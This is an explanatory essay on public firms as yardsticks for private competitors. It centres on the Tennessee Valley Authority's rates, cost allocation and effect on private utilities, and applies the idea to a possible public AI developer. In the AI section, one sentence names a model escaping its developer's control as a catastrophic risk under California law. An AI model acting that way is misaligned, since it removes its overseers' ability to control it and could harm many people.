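# Publicly owned firms as yardsticks for private competitors, from the Tennessee Valley Authority to AI developers

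## What a public yardstick is and how it could work

A public yardstick is a publicly owned firm whose prices or practices people use to judge and discipline private firms in the same industry. The government leaves most of the industry in private hands, runs one firm openly, and hopes that the others will have to charge less, serve better or take more care. The phrase became common in American politics in the 1930s, during a long fight over electricity. The best-known example is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933 and that sold power in the south-eastern states.

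The same question arises in artificial intelligence (AI), where a handful of private companies build the most capable systems. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines it as a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A public AI developer is a body owned by one or more governments that trains and offers its own AI models. A government shareholding in a private company is different. President Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders have both shown interest in the United States taking equity stakes in AI companies, as PYMNTS reported in *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes in AI* (2026). Such a stake would give the public a share of the profits and perhaps some votes, but it would not create a separate firm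 to compare with the private ones.

### Natural monopoly and the missing price

Electricity distribution is the standard example of a natural monopoly, an industry in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several. The economist Paul Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, writes the condition as

C(Q) < C(q1) + C(q2) + … + C(qk)

where Q is the market's total output, the q's are the portions that k separate firms would produce, and C is the cost of producing each amount. Suppose the wires for a town cost $1 million a year however much current they carry, and each kilowatt-hour costs a further 2 cents. One company selling 50 million kilowatt-hours has an average cost of 4 cents. Two companies with their own wires and half the customers each have an average cost of 6 cents. A second supplier therefore wastes money, but a single supplier can charge far more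 than 4 cents, because its customers have nowhere else to go.

American cities first regulated electric companies through franchises, contracts that let a company use the streets on agreed terms. Many of these contracts broke down as costs and technology changed and companies spread over many towns. In 1907 New York and Wisconsin gave the job to state commissions, and by 1920, Joskow reports, more than two-thirds of the states had one. The commissioners, with a staff of engineers and accountants, set the rates (prices per kilowatt-hour) for investor-owned utilities, which are private companies that supply electricity, usually as regulated local monopolies. In outline, the commission allowed a company enough revenue to cover its operating costs and the wear on its equipment, plus a fair percentage return on its "rate base", the value of the property it used to serve the public.

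The rates a company could charge then depended on that value. In an ordinary trade, a buyer can judge a seller's costs by what rivals charge, but the commissions of the 1920s had no rival prices to compare. Their task was harder still because the law required them to find the "present value" of a company's property. Valuations differed widely in a 1923 Missouri telephone case that reached the U.S. Supreme Court. Southwestern Bell had recorded the cost of its plant as $22.9 million. Its engineers estimated that building the same system new would cost $35.1 million, or $31.4 million after depreciation. The state commission valued the plant at $20.4 million, and the Court valued it at $25 million or more. A 6 per cent return would be about $1.2 million a year on the commission's figure and about $1.9 million on the company's depreciated figure.

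Justice Louis Brandeis agreed that the commission had set rates too low but thought the whole method unsound. Utilities seldom change hands, he wrote, so they have no market price. A commission can't work out a utility's value from its earnings either, because the earnings depend on the rate the commission is trying to set, a problem Brandeis called a "vicious circle". He also gave an example of what could happen when prices rose, using a plant that cost $1 million, three-quarters of it paid for with 5 per cent bonds and the rest with shares. If construction prices were 75 per cent higher ten years later and the going return was 8 per cent, the company could claim $140,000 a year. The bondholders would still get $37,500, and the shareholders would collect $102,500 on their $250,000, a return of 41 per cent.

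Brandeis's remedy was to base rates on the money investors had prudently put in. The rate base would then have been a matter of record, but a commission still could not have used it to tell whether a better-run company could have done the job for less. Towards the end of his opinion, he observed that anyone who really wanted to know a utility's value would ask what an equally efficient substitute would cost to build. A public utility with open books comes close to being that substitute.

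The commissions' record is less clearly bad than their critics supposed. In 1962 the economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland compared electricity prices in the early 1920s between states with and without state regulation, and reported a difference of under 5 per cent. Sam Peltzman explained in the Chicago Booth Review (1993) that a coding error had shrunk the result. Once corrected, the same data imply that regulation lowered prices by about a fourth, though the estimate is statistically weak and later work has superseded it. The argument for a yardstick therefore requires only that the commissions lacked a good standard of comparison, not that they achieved nothing.

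### The yardstick and the birch rod

Franklin D. Roosevelt, then governor of New York and the Democratic candidate for president, took up the problem on 21 September 1932 in his *Campaign Address in Portland, Oregon on Public Utilities*. He did not object to commissions in principle, but he complained that utility companies had often obtained the selection of their own regulators, and that the New York commission had come to see itself as an umpire between company and customer instead of acting for the customer. He also accused the companies of inflating the capital on which the public paid a return, by $520 million among the main companies that the Federal Trade Commission had examined so far. He asked for published accounts, federal control of holding companies, and Brandeis's prudent-investment rule.

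He went further, arguing that inspection and supervision could not always get a fair deal out of a monopoly, so any community unhappy with its private utility had a right to set up its own service after a referendum. He described public ownership as both a "yardstick" and a "birch rod" in the cupboard, which a parent takes out only when scolding has failed.

The rod and the yardstick are different mechanisms, although Roosevelt ran them together. When he first used the word "yardstick", he said that the mere fact that a community *could* vote to create one would, in most cases, guarantee good service and low rates. That describes the rod, because a utility that hasn't been built has no costs to compare with a private company's. Later in the speech he named four government power developments, on the St. Lawrence, at Muscle Shoals on the Tennessee, at Boulder Dam and on the Columbia, and called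 each a national yardstick. These would be working plants whose costs people could read.

A yardstick in the strict sense has to exist and be accurate, and it affects a private company only when somebody uses the measurement. A threat can work for years without being carried out, as long as the company believes that it will be. *Yardsticking It to the Man, Then and Now*, by the law professor Shelley Welton, draws much the same distinction between a standard for judging private utilities and the threat of public power, which might discipline them or end in their replacement.

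Roosevelt did not want either device to lead to a public takeover of the industry. He told the Portland audience that utilities should, as a general rule, stay in private hands. Even at publicly owned dams, he said, private companies should have the first chance to carry and distribute the power, at rates that gave them only a reasonable profit.

### Four channels

The two images do not cover every way in which a public firm might change its rivals' conduct. Where customers can choose between sellers there is a third way, and where firms are hurrying to develop a new technology there is a fourth:

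- comparison, in which regulators, courts or voters judge private firms against the public one;
- the threat of replacement, in which a private firm behaves better for fear that a public body will take over or duplicate its service;
- competition for customers, in which the public firm wins buyers and its rivals improve their offer to get them back;
- a change in the pace of a technological race, in which private firms speed up or slow down according to what the public firm does.

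A public yardstick is useful only if the firms being compared are alike. J. D. Ross, who ran Seattle's municipal power system, wrote in *How Long Is the Yardstick?* (1935) that generating plants made up only four or five inches of the electrical yardstick. The other thirty-one or thirty-two inches were the cost of getting the current from the plant to the customer. A federal dam that sold cheap power to private distributors would therefore have been a yardstick for only a small part of a household's bill. Differences in financing also distort the comparison. Roosevelt described Boulder Dam as repaying the government's investment over fifty years at 4 per cent interest, whereas many utilities that borrowed in 1920 were, according to Brandeis, paying 10 per cent on thirty-year bonds. Part of any price gap would reflect cheaper credit and the date of the loan rather than the quality of management.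 The TVA's critics and defenders would argue for years over how to adjust for such differences.

Someone must also have the power to act on the comparison. In Andrei Shleifer's model, from *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), a regulator sets each firm's price from the costs of other, identical firms. Since a firm's own costs don't affect its price, it keeps whatever it saves, and in the model each firm cuts costs to the socially efficient level. The firms can all be private, but a public firm is most useful where the private ones all hide their costs or all inflate them in the same way.

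The threat of replacement works only if a public body has the legal right to enter the market, the money to do so and the support of voters. The company must also believe that good conduct will keep the public body out, since a firm that expects to lose its business anyway has little reason to improve. Public entry that takes little business from a private firm meets little opposition, but it is also a weak threat. Welton points out that the rural electrification programmes of the 1930s mostly served farms that private utilities had declined to connect. The companies had little to lose, so their opposition stayed limited, though some put up "spite lines" to draw off the wealthiest customers. A public takeover today would take profitable territory that a utility already serves, and utilities in Boulder, Colorado, and in Maine spent heavily to prevent one.

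A public firm can compete for customers only if buyers can switch to it and it has enough capacity and a good enough product to serve them. A household on a single set of wires cannot switch, so such competition matters less for electricity than for services such as insurance, where a government can offer a public option alongside private plans. If the public firm's managers simply maximise profit, the market gains one more competitor, but public ownership adds nothing. Economists study cases where the managers have other goals under the name of mixed oligopoly, a market with few sellers in which at least one public firm competes with profit-seeking ones.

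The last channel matters most for AI. Precautions take time, so a firm that fears coming second has a reason to skip them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes competition among AI companies this way. According to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), OpenAI's safety framework provides for an assessment of competitive dynamics that makes the company more tolerant of releasing dangerous capabilities, never less. If rivals' releases can loosen a firm's safeguards, a public developer that held back a dangerous model would at least not add to the pressure.

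That restraint will matter only if private developers regard the public one as a serious competitor and can see what it is doing. But a serious public competitor's progress could also make private developers hurry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) raises the possibility that other states would also respond by racing and take shortcuts on safety. It is therefore uncertain whether a public developer would slow its competitors or speed them up, whereas the direction of a cheap public electricity supplier's effect on its neighbours' rates is clear.

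### Why safety is harder to match than price

A buyer notices a lower price and keeps the saving. If a public firm charges $10 less for the same service, its customers are $10 better off and its rivals' customers have a reason to leave. Safety often works differently because of externalities, which are harms or benefits to people who are neither buyer nor seller.

Suppose a precaution costs $10 per customer and prevents $2 of expected harm to the customer and $30 to strangers. The net benefit to society is $22. But if a firm takes the precaution and raises its price by $10, each customer pays $10 for $2 of protection, and many will switch to a less careful seller. A subsidy could let the public firm take the precaution without raising its price and losing those customers, but its private rivals would still gain almost nothing by copying it.

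The harms that worry legislators working on AI are largely of this kind. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It covers incidents such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, either of which could harm people who never used the model. Some safety measures do benefit customers. A company that lets an AI system handle its files will pay for one that doesn't leak or delete them. Competition for customers can push developers to take this sort of care, but it may also push them away from precautions that mainly benefit outsiders.

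Safety is also hard to measure. Electricity bills show a price in cents per kilowatt-hour, but there is no common unit for the care a developer takes. Because disasters are rare, a careless firm can go years without one. *Catastrophic Liability* describes companies' testing and risk management as often highly opaque. The California law requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, although they may black out passages to protect trade secrets or security. A regulator could compare those documents with a public developer's to see which tests a private company had left out. It would be much harder to tell from the documents alone whether the company had carried out the tests it listed, and carried them out well.

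## How the Tennessee Valley Authority's yardstick was built and measured

The TVA's electricity rates were low from the start, but the cost of supplying the power was hard to establish because its dams also controlled floods and kept the river navigable. Through the 1930s, the TVA's critics and defenders argued over whether the low rates were due to good management or to taxpayers covering part of the cost.

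### From a wartime dam to a power business

The TVA grew out of a First World War munitions project. The federal government needed nitrates for explosives and set out to build two nitrate plants and a hydroelectric dam, later called Wilson Dam, at Muscle Shoals on the Tennessee River in Alabama. The works cost about $129 million (Neuburger 2024, *Power and Politics in the Tennessee Valley*). Congress then argued for more than a decade over whether public or private operators should run them. Senator George Norris of Nebraska pressed for public operation, but Calvin Coolidge vetoed one bill in 1928 and Herbert Hoover vetoed another in 1931 (American Heritage). Franklin Roosevelt took up Norris's plan and signed the Tennessee Valley Authority Act on 18 May 1933.

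Most of the Act dealt with the river, fertiliser and regional development. The power clauses were short but gave the TVA's three directors considerable discretion. They could sell any electricity the TVA did not need and build lines to carry it. They had to give preference to states, counties, towns and non-profit cooperatives over private companies. Sales to industry were a secondary purpose, meant to keep the plants busy and hold down rates for homes and farms. The Act called for the lowest possible rates, but no commission reviewed them, so the TVA itself decided whether they were fair.

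The preference clause offered a way around a problem J. D. Ross had described, that a yardstick might cover only the price of power at the dam. By supplying towns and cooperatives and writing retail rates into their contracts, the TVA could set an example for the full price that customers paid.

Wendell Willkie was president of Commonwealth and Southern, a holding company (one that controls other companies by owning their shares) whose subsidiaries served much of the valley. At congressional hearings in April 1933, he and his managers accepted that the government could build dams and generate power but objected to its distributing and marketing the power, according to Financial History (2022).

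The TVA's directors disagreed on the point. Arthur Morgan, the chairman, was an engineer who cared most about planning the region. Less than two weeks after the board first met, he told Willkie that the TVA did not mean to interfere with the companies' business, and he expected to sell them its power. David Lilienthal, a lawyer who had served on Wisconsin's utility commission, wanted a power policy in place before any talk of cooperation. The policy appeared in late August. It began by declaring electricity "a public business" and committed the TVA to serving the public interest even where a private company would suffer.

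Few towns could buy power from the TVA at first, because few owned their wires. Tupelo, Mississippi, did, and it was fairly close to Wilson Dam. In 1933 it signed a preliminary agreement to buy wholesale power starting in February 1934. Meanwhile, the TVA had to keep selling power from the dam to a Commonwealth and Southern subsidiary, the only buyer with lines to carry it.

On 4 January 1934 the TVA and Commonwealth and Southern agreed to share the market. The company would sell the TVA some of its lines, and the TVA would not pursue the company's existing customers outside the area those lines served. If the agreement had lasted, a public and a private system would have run side by side, with settled boundaries and costs that people could compare. It would also have weakened the threat that the TVA would replace the company, since the TVA had promised not to pursue the customers the company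 most feared losing.

### The bet on demand

Lilienthal set the TVA's rates before it had generated any power. A household using 1,200 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about $32, an average of 2.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The average customer of the Commonwealth and Southern companies in the area used about 735 kilowatt-hours a year and paid about $38, or about 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. The TVA household would therefore get 63 per cent more electricity for less money. At 2.7 cents, a distributor would have had to sell a household about 1,400 kilowatt-hours to collect $38, nearly twice what the companies' average customer used.

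The reasoning was that poles, wires and dams cost much the same however much electricity is sold. In the earlier example of a town with a single electric company, doubling sales to 100 million kilowatt-hours would cut the average cost from 4 cents to 3. Private companies usually based their rates on existing use, but Lilienthal based the TVA's on the costs he expected once its plants were working at their best level, so for its first few years the yardstick rested on a forecast. He relied on cheap power to persuade people to buy the appliances that would raise demand to that level.

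Historians have disagreed about how careful the forecast was. Neuburger quotes a 1944 study by the Twentieth Century Fund, which held that the TVA's planners had real figures from Wilson Dam's operations, low-rate public systems such as Tacoma's, and a three-year study of distribution costs in New York. The historian Thomas McCraw found that the planners had put an essentially arbitrary value on the dam, argued over details and finished in a great hurry.

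Demand responded to the lower price. In the area that the TVA came to serve, the average household used about 600 kilowatt-hours in 1933 and 1,331 in 1940. The national average also grew as incomes recovered and appliances spread, but only from about 600 to 924. The average household bill in the TVA area still fell, from $35.00 to $28.62, because the extra use did not fully offset the lower price. To make a profit, the TVA also needed many more customers and lower unit costs. Its power business had lost a total of about $750,000 by the middle of 1938. It made $1.4 million the next year and stayed profitable through the 1940s.

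### Dividing the cost of a dam

A hydroelectric plant costs very little to run once built. In the year to June 1936, the TVA spent $142,820 operating and maintaining the plant at Wilson Dam, which produced 467 million kilowatt-hours. That is 0.3 mills per kilowatt-hour (a mill is a tenth of a cent), according to Jenness (1938), in *Economic Aspects of the Federal Government's Power Program*, a business-school thesis that favoured regulated private ownership. Nearly all the cost of such power is the yearly charge on the money spent to build the dam, so the cost depends on how much of that money is assigned to power.

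Turbines produce only power, and locks help only boats. The wall and the reservoir serve every purpose at once, and theirs is a joint cost. Suppose a dam costs $100 million, of which $40 million is for power alone and $60 million is joint. It produces 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and interest and other capital charges come to 6 per cent. The cost of the power then depends on the share of the joint cost that it has to bear:

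| Share of joint cost charged to power | Power investment | Capital cost per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | 2.4 mills |
| One third | $60 million | 3.6 mills |
| All | $100 million | 6.0 mills |

The dam, the river and the electricity are the same in each row. Charging power only for its own equipment makes sense if power is a by-product of work on the river, and the TVA had a legal reason to describe it that way. Early in 1935 a federal judge held the power programme unconstitutional because it went far beyond selling the incidental surplus from a navigation or defence project. Congress responded by directing the TVA to run its dams primarily for navigation and flood control, and to generate power so far as that allowed. As Jenness pointed out, calling the power incidental could justify charging it very little, but a yardstick for private companies had to carry a full share of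 the costs.

The U.S. Code's *Allocation and charge of value and cost of plants to particular objects* made the TVA's own board responsible for working out how much of the first dams' value or cost belonged to flood control, navigation, fertiliser, national defence and power. The Code also requires the TVA to keep complete accounts of its power costs for Congress, regulators and the public. The TVA published its rates in 1933 but its first allocation report, on the Wilson, Norris and Wheeler dams, only in 1938. *Tennessee Valley Authority Program*, part of a federal review published in 1950, lists seven such reports and notes that the TVA entered Wilson Dam at an estimated value rather than at what it had cost.

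The TVA considered more than a dozen methods and chose one called alternative justifiable expenditure. Planners first estimate what it would be reasonable to spend on a separate system for each purpose. They subtract what the real system spends on that purpose alone. What remains is a measure of how much the purpose gains from sharing the dams, and each purpose pays a share of the joint cost in proportion to it. For sixteen dams in operation in 1945, the calculation came out as follows, in millions of dollars:

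| Purpose | Separate system | Direct cost in the real system | Remainder | Share of joint cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 225.5 | 41.3 | 184.3 | 30% |
| Flood control | 227.7 | 47.3 | 180.4 | 30% |
| Power | 374.9 | 128.6 | 246.3 | 40% |

The method is reasonable, but its result depends on estimates for separate systems that nobody ever built. If the power system had been valued at only $300 million, power's share would have dropped from 40 to 32 per cent. An engineering paper, *Allocation of the Tennessee Valley Authority Projects* (1943), argued that such disputes mattered less than they seemed to, because each purpose's direct costs stay the same however the joint cost is divided. In the example above, charging power with another tenth of the joint cost raises its investment from $60 million to $66 million.

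A commentary from the free-market Foundation for Economic Education raised a different objection, that the TVA assigned 64 per cent of its construction costs and 42 per cent of its common costs to power, while a private company whose dam holds back floods must recover every dollar from its electricity customers. This is a serious point against the yardstick, and a fairer allocation would not answer it. A correct division of joint costs shows whether the TVA's power covered its share of the costs, but not whether a private company could have matched the price, since no one was going to pay the company for navigation and flood control.

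Still, joint costs can account for only a modest part of the difference in household rates. In March 1936, Lilienthal valued the TVA's wholesale power at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour. If the true cost had been twice that, a household's rate would have had to rise by about 0.4 cents, while the gap between the TVA's rate and the companies' was 2.5 cents.

### Taxes, interest and depreciation

Taxes and financing made a larger difference. Jenness compared the TVA's accounts for 1936 with those of three Commonwealth and Southern companies in the same region. As a share of revenue, the charges were:

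| | Taxes | Interest | Depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVA | 3.9% | none | none |
| Alabama Power | 14.2% | 25.9% | 9.5% |
| Georgia Power | 10.6% | 23.6% | 6.5% |
| Tennessee Electric Power | 16.8% | 18.1% | 8.4% |

The three items took between 41 and 50 per cent of the private companies' revenue. The companies' average household customer paid 5.2 cents in 1933, and the same share of that rate is 2.1 to 2.6 cents, about equal to the full difference between the two rates.

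The TVA based its low rates on a forecast of future costs, so missing charges don't fully explain them. Lilienthal told Congress in 1936 that the power business would earn enough to cover 3.5 per cent interest, 3 per cent depreciation and 1 per cent taxes on its investment, but the early accounts couldn't show whether it was doing so. The TVA's annual report also gave separate statements for only nine of the 23 local operations that delivered power from Wilson Dam to customers in 1936. All nine were profitable, and Jenness wondered whether the others were losing money.

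Commonwealth and Southern's accountants tried to fill the gap by combining the TVA's figures with those of its distributors and charging the 7.5 per cent that Lilienthal had promised. For the year to June 1936 they found an average of 15,000 customers, who paid $42.30 each. Running the system cost $29.00 per customer, fixed charges came to $34.50, and the power, at Lilienthal's 4 mills plus an allowance for losses, cost $9.68. The total was $73.18, so the system lost almost $31 per customer.

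These figures came from an interested party, but the arithmetic is sound and the assumptions about capital charges were Lilienthal's own. The weakness is that the figures are for 1936, when the network was new and still signing people up. Nearly half the cost was the network's fixed charge, which would fall per household as more of them joined. The accountants had shown that the bet had not yet paid off, but it was too early to expect that it would have.

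Later figures partly support both sides. The TVA's first three annual reports showed a total surplus of $1.35 million on electricity. Later accounts for the same years, which include depreciation, show a loss of about $147,000, so the critics had been right about the early reports. By 1950 the TVA was setting aside $10.7 million a year for depreciation and still earning 5.8 per cent on its power investment, including the allocated part of the dams. It still differed from private utilities on taxes. It paid no federal income tax, and its payments to states and counties in place of taxes came to about 4 per cent of revenue, about the same share as in 1936.

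### Willkie, Lilienthal and Morgan

In a newspaper advertisement of January 1937, which Jenness quotes at length, Willkie also blamed the threat of subsidised government competition for the weaker performance of Commonwealth and Southern's six southern companies compared with its five northern ones. The two groups had about the same number of customers, but industrial sales since 1933 had grown by 52 per cent in the north and 18.3 per cent in the south. The northern companies had refinanced more than $250 million of debt and other senior securities at the low interest rates of the day. The southern companies had been unable to refinance any, and they planned to spend $16 million on construction when they needed about $33 million.

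The sales comparison is weak evidence, because factories in Michigan and Ohio had no reason to recover from the Depression at the same speed as those in Georgia and Alabama. The financing figures are more persuasive, because a lender has good reason to hesitate over even a well-run company if it may soon lose its customers to a public system. But lenders were afraid that public systems would replace private companies, so a public firm that kept to a fixed territory and published honest accounts would have worried them much less.

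Lilienthal replied with the pricing theory. He thought the companies' rates were unjustifiably high and beyond what most people in the valley could afford, and that cheap power would create enough demand to pay for itself. He also thought public bodies should distribute the power. Morgan did not. He wanted cheap electricity to reach as many people as possible, whoever owned the wires, and worried that a fight over ownership would endanger the TVA's other work. The kind of cooperative arrangement Morgan favored would have kept private companies in the valley to compare with the public system, but it would also have let them set the retail price.

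The quarrel became public, and Roosevelt removed Morgan from the board on 23 March 1938, according to *Tennessee Valley Authority 1933-1939*. A joint committee of Congress spent the following year investigating his complaints of mismanagement. Time magazine reported that the committee split. The majority, five Democrats and one Republican, found that the TVA had carried out its main purposes honestly and efficiently and that Morgan's charges had no foundation. The finding cleared Lilienthal, but honest administrators could still disagree about how to divide a dam's costs. In 1984 a federal appeals court, cited by Neuburger, said the yardstick idea was widely considered something of a failure because utilities' rates are so hard to compare.

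### From yardstick to monopoly

By the time the committee reported, the companies the TVA was supposed to be measured against were leaving the valley. The 1934 truce had broken down once they found they could hold the TVA off in court. Lawsuits began that September, and in December 1936 a judge stopped the power programme with an injunction that lasted until January 1938. The companies eventually lost in the Supreme Court. In 1936 it upheld the sale of power from Wilson Dam, in 1938 it dismissed a challenge to federal loans and grants for towns that wanted to build rival distribution systems, and in 1939 it held that Tennessee Electric Power and others had no legal right to be free of competition.

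Time reported that Willkie had meanwhile made a standing offer to sell the whole of Commonwealth and Southern to the government before the TVA took it apart, but he settled for selling the part in Tennessee. In May 1939 the TVA, 24 towns and cities and 11 cooperatives agreed to buy the properties of Tennessee Electric Power and a smaller affiliate for $78.6 million. The TVA took the power stations and transmission lines, and the local bodies took the distribution wires. By one account that Neuburger cites, the lawsuits got Willkie twice the price first negotiated. Lilienthal told Roosevelt that there would be no more big private utilities in the valley.

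After 1939 the TVA could still be compared with companies in neighbouring states, and it could still threaten to expand into their territory. In the late 1940s it began planning coal plants to meet rising demand, and private utilities across the south-east feared that its cheap power would spread. In 1959 Congress stopped appropriating money for the power programme and let the TVA issue its own bonds, but barred it from supplying places outside the area it had served on 1 July 1957. Both sides wanted the deal, and President Eisenhower told the TVA's board that utility executives were telephoning him at night to urge him to sign. The boundary, which became known as "the fence", ended the threat that the TVA would replace neighbouring utilities.

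It also left the TVA's customers to pay for its mistakes. From 1966 the TVA planned seventeen nuclear reactors to meet a growth in demand that never came. It could not sell the surplus beyond the fence or ask Congress to cover the cost, so it raised rates by 23 per cent in 1970 and 9 per cent in 1972, then at least seven more times during the 1980s. Its debt reached $27.4 billion in 1997. The TVA did not have to justify those increases to an outside commission, as a regulated private monopoly would have.

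Neuburger attributes the TVA's later conduct to its reliance on borrowing and its inability to seek new customers, which mean it has to keep the ones it has. The original contracts required local distributors to buy all their power from the TVA for twenty years. Later contracts let them leave with four years' notice, and contracts after that required ten. In 2019 the TVA introduced contracts that renew automatically every year and require twenty years' notice to end. In 2021 four distributors asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to let them bring in other suppliers' power over the TVA's lines, but they lost.

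One town, Bristol, Virginia, did leave the TVA for a private supplier, after obtaining a special exemption in a 1992 energy law. *Not Just Another Utility* (Welton, Phillips and Luke, 2025) credits the switch with savings of around $70 million over seven years. The TVA threatened legal action and tried to lure away the town's large industrial customers. For a while, the private supplier's price was a yardstick for the TVA, which charged more. Then wholesale prices rose in the deregulated market, and Bristol returned to the TVA in 2008.

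The TVA now supplies 153 local power companies, which serve about ten million people. In 2019 its household rates were lower than those of more than half of utilities, and its industrial rates were lower than those of three-quarters, though increases in 2023 and 2024 may have changed the ranking. But household bills are above the national average, which Welton and colleagues link to cuts in the TVA's energy-efficiency programmes. The rate per kilowatt-hour was the right measure in 1933, when the aim was to get people to use more electricity, but it is a poorer guide to what customers pay once they use a great deal.

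Control of the TVA is also unsettled. President Trump fired two of its directors in April 2025 without giving a reason, which left the board too small to act. Welton and colleagues consider ending the TVA's monopoly so that local distributors could buy power elsewhere, but they would rather keep the TVA as a public testing ground for clean energy, with a stronger board and more public say in its plans. Ending the monopoly would make the TVA a more useful yardstick, because distributors could compare its price with outside offers and choose between them.

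## What happened to private electricity rates

Electricity became much cheaper for households in the Tennessee Valley after 1933, but a public yardstick is also meant to lower private companies' rates. The evidence on whether public power did this comes from the companies around the valley and from thousands of towns nationwide that owned their electric systems or might have bought them.

### Prices inside and outside the valley

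In 1950 a federal commission on water policy set out the case for the TVA's influence. It reported that between 1933 and 1950 the average price per kilowatt-hour for households fell by 75 per cent in the TVA's area and by 47 per cent nationally. In cents per kilowatt-hour, the averages were:

| | 1933 | 1940 | 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVA area | 5.83 | 2.15 | 1.54 |
| Alabama | no figure | 2.69 | 2.18 |
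| United States | 5.52 | 3.92 | 2.98 |

Alabama makes the best comparison, because Alabama Power, a private company, served most of the state. In 1933 Commonwealth and Southern's companies in the region charged an average of 5.2 cents a kilowatt-hour, about 6 per cent less than the national average. By 1940 Alabama's average price was 31 per cent below the national one. Over the next nine years Alabama's price fell by 19 per cent and the national price by 24 per cent. So if the TVA lowered its neighbours' prices, it did so mainly in its early years. The Alabama average may include northern towns that bought TVA power, which would make the private company look cheaper than it was.

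Average prices are also a poor measure of whether a company has cut its rates, because they can fall while the rates stay the same. Suppose a company charges 6 cents for each of the first 50 kilowatt-hours a month and 2 cents for each one after that. A household using 50 pays $3, or 6 cents each. If it buys a refrigerator and a range and uses 150, it pays $5, or 3.3 cents each, a drop of 44 per cent. Between 1933 and 1949 average household use rose by 171 per cent nationally and by 360 per cent in the TVA area, so some of the fall in average prices in both places came from customers buying more electricity at the lower rates. Recovery from the Depression accounts for part of that extra use.

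Financial History reports that Alabama Power and Tennessee Electric Power also cut their rates, by an average of 30 per cent in the TVA's first years, and that the private companies around the valley still made respectable profits. The TVA may not have caused these cuts, because Georgia Power, a neighbouring company, had made a similar one before the TVA existed. Its 1932 newspaper advertisement, *25% Decrease in Electric Rates*, announced that the average price to its household customers had fallen by a quarter between 1928 and 1931. Those customers were using 58.8 per cent more electricity, and their bills had risen by 18.8 per cent.

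A fall of 25 per cent in three years is almost as fast as the later cuts. But the advertised figure partly reflects rising use, and companies also faced public pressure before 1933. Congress had been arguing about public operation of Muscle Shoals for most of the 1920s, so southern companies already had an incentive to appear reasonable.

The 1950 commission also compared the wholesale prices that private companies charged rural cooperatives. In the year to June 1949, these ranged from 0.64 to 0.76 cents per kilowatt-hour in South Carolina, Georgia, Alabama and Mississippi, and from 1.12 to 1.44 cents in five north-eastern states. Cooperatives in five south-western states with a federal power agency nearby paid 0.63 to 0.74 cents, while those in six states to the north, with no such agency nearby, paid 0.93 to 1.44 cents. A cooperative within reach of a federal supplier could buy from it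 instead, so a private company that wanted the cooperative's business had to charge close to the federal price.

But the regions differed in other ways. The commission argued that cheap water power could not explain the gap between the South-East and the North-East, since each had nearly 12 million kilowatts of it. But those figures included undeveloped sites, which could not lower rates. The south-western comparison is weaker still, because Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana had cheap gas and oil. The TVA itself complained of their advantage in a report that the economist Sennholz quotes in *TVA Reports* (1965).

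Federal loans for rural electrification may also explain some low private rates. The share of American farms with electricity rose from 10.9 per cent in 1934 to 86.3 per cent in 1950, largely through cooperatives that borrowed from the government. These cooperatives could also apply for loans to build their own generating plants, so a private company might have charged them a low price for fear that they would do so, regardless of the TVA's accounts.

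The TVA was sure that its low rates affected rates in surrounding areas, and compared them to a pebble sending ripples across a pond. It said that private companies' household rates tended to be lower the closer the companies were to the valley. It added that nine large companies next to its territory had increased their earnings on common stock more than tenfold between 1937 and 1960, against about fourfold for large private utilities generally. Sennholz replied that better technology and rising productivity had brought rates down, and that almost any utility would show higher earnings than in the depressed late 1930s.

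Sennholz was right about the earnings. Southern companies were in particular trouble in 1937, when Willkie complained that they could not refinance their debts, so measuring growth from that year makes their performance look better than it was. But technology is a poor explanation for the pattern of rates, because it was available to companies everywhere. Cheap hydropower or coal might explain why rates were lower near the valley. Showing that the TVA was responsible would require evidence that its neighbours' rates fell faster than other companies' after it arrived, allowing for differences in fuel, use and income.

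Neighbouring private utilities did not match the TVA's rates. Congress's auditors at GAO found in *Information On Selected Aspects Of The Power Operations* that household rates in the TVA area in 1974 were still between 27.8 and 47.7 per cent below those of the utilities they used for comparison. Private companies paid taxes that the TVA did not, so they were never likely to match its rates fully.

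### Threats that worked before anyone built a plant

The threat of replacement, which Roosevelt called a birch rod, is easier to see in single cases than in averages. In an early case in Washington, D.C., according to Time, the Potomac Electric Power Company had spent years fighting its regulators in court when Congress took up a bill to dam the Potomac above the city and sell public power. The Senate passed it without a dissenting vote. Before the House could act, the company dropped its lawsuits and, in 1924, accepted an agreed valuation of its property. It could earn 7.5 per cent on that value, and half of any profit above this would go to customers as lower rates.

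The highest household rate in Washington fell from 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to 3.9 cents by 1935, the lowest in any American city of 100,000 people or more, while the company's return averaged 10 per cent. The company settled when it did because of the dam bill, but the later cuts owe more to the settlement's terms, which let the company keep half of what it gained by selling more power or running its plant more cheaply. In 1932 the regulators lowered the basic return to 7 per cent and reduced the company's share of the extra profit. Many people condemned this as a breach of faith, and a company has less reason to make such a bargain if it expects regulators to reopen it whenever the company does well.

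New York City tried the same approach, which Time called "Regulation-by-Agitation", in 1935. Mayor Fiorello LaGuardia proposed a municipal power plant, and Roosevelt promised him federal money. The chairman of Consolidated Gas, whose subsidiaries supplied the city's electricity, then offered to postpone a request for higher rates and proposed a plan like Washington's, beginning with an immediate cut. LaGuardia asked for 20 per cent at once.

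The Public Works Administration lent to local governments at low interest to create jobs. Its head, Harold Ickes, encouraged cities that disliked their electric rates to apply for funds to build a competing system. In some places the application alone led the private company to cut its rates, according to *The History of Economic Thought Surrounding the Public Utility Holding Company Act* (Reavis, 2007). Companies had good reason to take these applications seriously, because by the spring of 1939 more than $1.25 billion in public money had gone to more than 1,450 projects, according to the encyclopedia article *Public Power*.

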